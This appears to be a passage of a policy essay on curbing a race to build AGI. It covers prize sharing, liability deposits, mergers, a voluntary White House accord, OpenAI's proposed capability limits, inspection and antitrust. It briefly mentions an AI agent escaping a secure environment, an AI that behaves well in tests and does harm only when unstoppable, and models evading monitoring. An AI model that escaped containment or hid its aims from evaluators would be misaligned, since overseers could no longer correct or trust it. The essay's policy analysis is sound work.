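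Tan proposes giving part of the prize to the loser. In the earlier example, AGI is worth $50 billion to the winner, deploying it costs $10 billion, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each firm $500 billion. Deploying first is better by $30 billion.

Suppose the winner had to give its rival 37.5% of the prize, or $18.75 billion. Allowing for the 20% chance of failure, the loser could expect $15 billion. The winner could expect $25 billion, which falls to $15 billion after subtracting the $10 billion it spent on deployment, so neither firm would gain by going first.

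The loser's share would have to be larger if AGI were worth more. The loser would need about 48% for the firms to hold back until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly, and this figure approaches half as the potential disaster gets worse.

Tan borrows the idea of a windfall clause, a commitment by companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The share they must give away to deter racing depends heavily on who receives it. In the example, if all the money goes to the public, racing stops being worthwhile once the winner must give up 75% of the prize. If it goes to the rival instead, half that share is enough, because the transfer makes winning less valuable and losing more valuable.

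A firm that expects a large share for coming second has less reason to do the research at all. That may be desirable for a dangerous final step, but it would also discourage useful earlier work. Enforcement is an even harder problem, because a winner that dominates its rival militarily and economically, as Tan expects, could refuse to pay. Prize sharing seems more practical for commercial profits, which courts and tax authorities can collect.

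### Paying for accidents

Tan's other remedy is liability, which makes the firm that deploys an unsafe AI pay more for a disaster than its rival does. In the example, a payment of more than $150 billion would stop the race, because a 20% chance of paying $150 billion cancels the $30 billion advantage of going first.

Tan recommends a much larger payment, equal to twice each firm's loss, or $1 trillion here. A firm's own loss doesn't affect whether it would rather lead or follow, so the payment has to equal the harm to both firms. With this liability, neither firm would deploy AGI unless it was worth at least $262.5 billion, the value at which the expected gain covers the expected loss to both firms. This payment still excludes harm to everyone else, so the right amount for society would be higher.

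Tan accepts that no court could collect damages after a global disaster, and that liability would not deter a firm that expected its owners and creditors to die in one. Tan therefore proposes that firms deposit the money before they deploy, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A firm that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit whether or not a disaster followed.

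This differs from Tan's formula, in which the firm pays only if its AI turns out to be misaligned. The amount needed is smaller, because a guaranteed loss of $200 billion deters a firm as much as a 20% chance of losing $1 trillion. But if nobody can reliably tell whether an AI is safe, a certified firm would get its deposit back and could still cause a disaster.

Tan also concedes that no firm or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and treats the result as a reason to demand as large a deposit as is feasible. Such deposits suit serious accidents that people would survive, such as a power grid failure. Tan argues that they would also lower the risk of extinction, because the same misalignment could cause either kind of disaster and a firm cannot know in advance which it faces. This argument is plausible for careless engineering but less convincing for an AI that behaves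 well in every test and causes harm only when nobody can stop it.

A firm that expects total dominance may also be willing to lose its deposit. A penalty for unsafe deployment would not apply to a company that used an AI only in its own laboratory to build the next one, unless the rule counted internal use as deployment. For automated AI research, that gap could matter more than the size of the deposit.

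### Fewer competitors

Mergers reduce the number of companies in the race. In Gan's model, each company would use 11% of its compute for capability research if there were two companies and 50% if there were three. With two, the takeoff would last about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 53%, compared with 81% with four or five. A single company would have no rivals, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

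Mergers reduce the risk less in the earlier example based on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where the chance of disaster was 54% with five firms and 48% with two. Even if a single firm spent everything on safety, its AI would still have a 35% chance of causing a disaster. Mergers therefore help most when the danger comes from competition rather than from the technology itself.

Rivals could get some of the same benefit by pooling part of their research in a joint project while remaining separate companies in other markets. They would share the results, so none could use them to pull ahead. But each would still have a reason to keep its best ideas out of the project.

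A merger would also concentrate power. A company with the only advanced AI could charge what it liked, and governments would have no competitor to check its safety claims against. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, defends competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, but the concern would apply equally to a merged company it did not control.

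Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that public entry, in which a government starts its own cautious developer, improves welfare in some circumstances. The public developer adds a competitor, which tends to make a race worse, but if it won, its AI would be less likely to cause a disaster. Public entry could also leave a government in control of a powerful technology, which would change who holds the power without making it less concentrated.

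### What the companies have accepted

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies that make AI or chips joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord mainly concerns safety controls. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, form an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies would have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year.

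The Accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Each company would gain as much as before by finishing first.

The audits could still reduce danger by making companies do more safety work. If every company in Gan's model raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which would keep the chance from falling further. If they made the same safety effort under a common rule, the chance would be about 4%.

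Better safety research has a similar limit. If each month of research taught researchers 25% more, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% as long as companies kept to their original speed. But racing companies would speed up, bringing the chance back to 66%.

Gan's conclusion may be too strong if auditors can delay a dangerous project in practice. If a company has to fix a problem before its board committee will let it continue, it has accepted a kind of speed limit, even though the Accord does not mention one. But the Accord does not require companies to publish the audits, so outsiders might not know whether an audit had delayed a project.

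### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI's November proposal goes further than the Accord because it would limit capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

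Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki had proposed the idea a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because companies already calculate it and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. It misses what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to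 write code and solve scientific problems.

Some of OpenAI's own models show how much this can matter. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these approximate figures from Kaplan's reply, with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding a loss below 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that a company could alter its measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. A limit could even make AI more dangerous by pushing companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

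Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many governments wrote their AI rules on the assumption that companies would improve AI mainly through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. Companies in a race will shift their effort to methods the rules don't cover.

Kaplan instead favours several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. The full title of METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

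Companies might still race with a capability limit in place. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company could pass a limit once its ability to understand and monitor its AI reached a certain level, and the first to pass would gain a lead. This could turn part of the race into a contest to improve safety, which would be a gain, but it would also reward a company for persuading assessors that it had reached that level before it had.

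The proposal does not yet specify who the assessors would be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it specifies no initial limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

OpenAI presents shared limits as a way to keep cautious companies from falling behind. According to Constantin, the company says that halting work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent escaped a secure environment, came "at a real competitive cost". By its own account, then, OpenAI sees lost ground as a drawback of safety, although it accepted that drawback for a time.

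### Checking compliance

The stricter a limit on research, the more a company gains by secretly breaking it. Suppose three companies agree to use only 0.06% of their compute for capability research, as under Gan's common rule, and one secretly uses another 1%. By Gan's formulas, that company would finish in about 45 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 75%. If the agreed limit were 7.7%, the same cheating would save it only about a month and raise its chance to 35%.

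An extra 1% would be hard to notice. A company could label the work as safety research, and some research does serve both purposes. A common rule might have to be much looser than the best one in Gan's model because inspectors could not enforce anything stricter.

Inspectors inside the companies would help. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track metrics such as how the company divides its compute.

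METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how such inspectors might check a company and publish their verdict without showing rivals how to copy its research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

The rival would have to trust METR, however, since it could not examine most of the important evidence itself. METR had access to the redacted evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure what it meant. An inspector can probably establish how many chips a company uses more easily than how close it is to automating its research.

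Even perfect inspection could set off the final rush described in the previous section, because a follower would learn that its rival is about to finish. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with prize sharing, so that the follower has less to fear from losing.

### Competition law and the protection of incumbents

An agreement between rivals to hold back better products can look much like a cartel. Competition authorities normally want companies to improve their products as fast as they can, and US law is especially harsh on rivals that agree to fix prices or restrict output.

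Antitrust law treats some cooperation on research more leniently. Gan points to US Department of Justice guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. This means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. The law firm Crowell & Moring has still warned that the Accord's plan for companies to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

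Gan suggests separating safety standards and limits on research from agreements about prices or output. In the model, a research limit frees compute for customers, who get more of the current AI but wait longer for better AI. The model has no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. A legally required limit would largely avoid the cartel problem, because the companies would be obeying a government order rather than making a private deal.

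A legal limit could still favour the companies that helped to write it. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among the critics who warn that government intervention may mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Smaller companies have already complained of being left out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that some were unhappy about a voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting with the largest AI companies in August.

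The design of a limit determines how much it helps incumbents. If every company may use only the same small share of its compute for research, the leaders keep their head start and their advantage in chips. Expensive audits also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. A cap on capability helps the companies behind for as long as it holds, because the leader has to stop at the cap while others catch up.

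Protecting incumbents may also make a race less dangerous. In both Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors increase the risk of catastrophe. By limiting the number of competitors, a rule that kept new companies out could therefore both improve safety and harm competition. A regulator could not tell from a company's support for the rule which effect it wanted.
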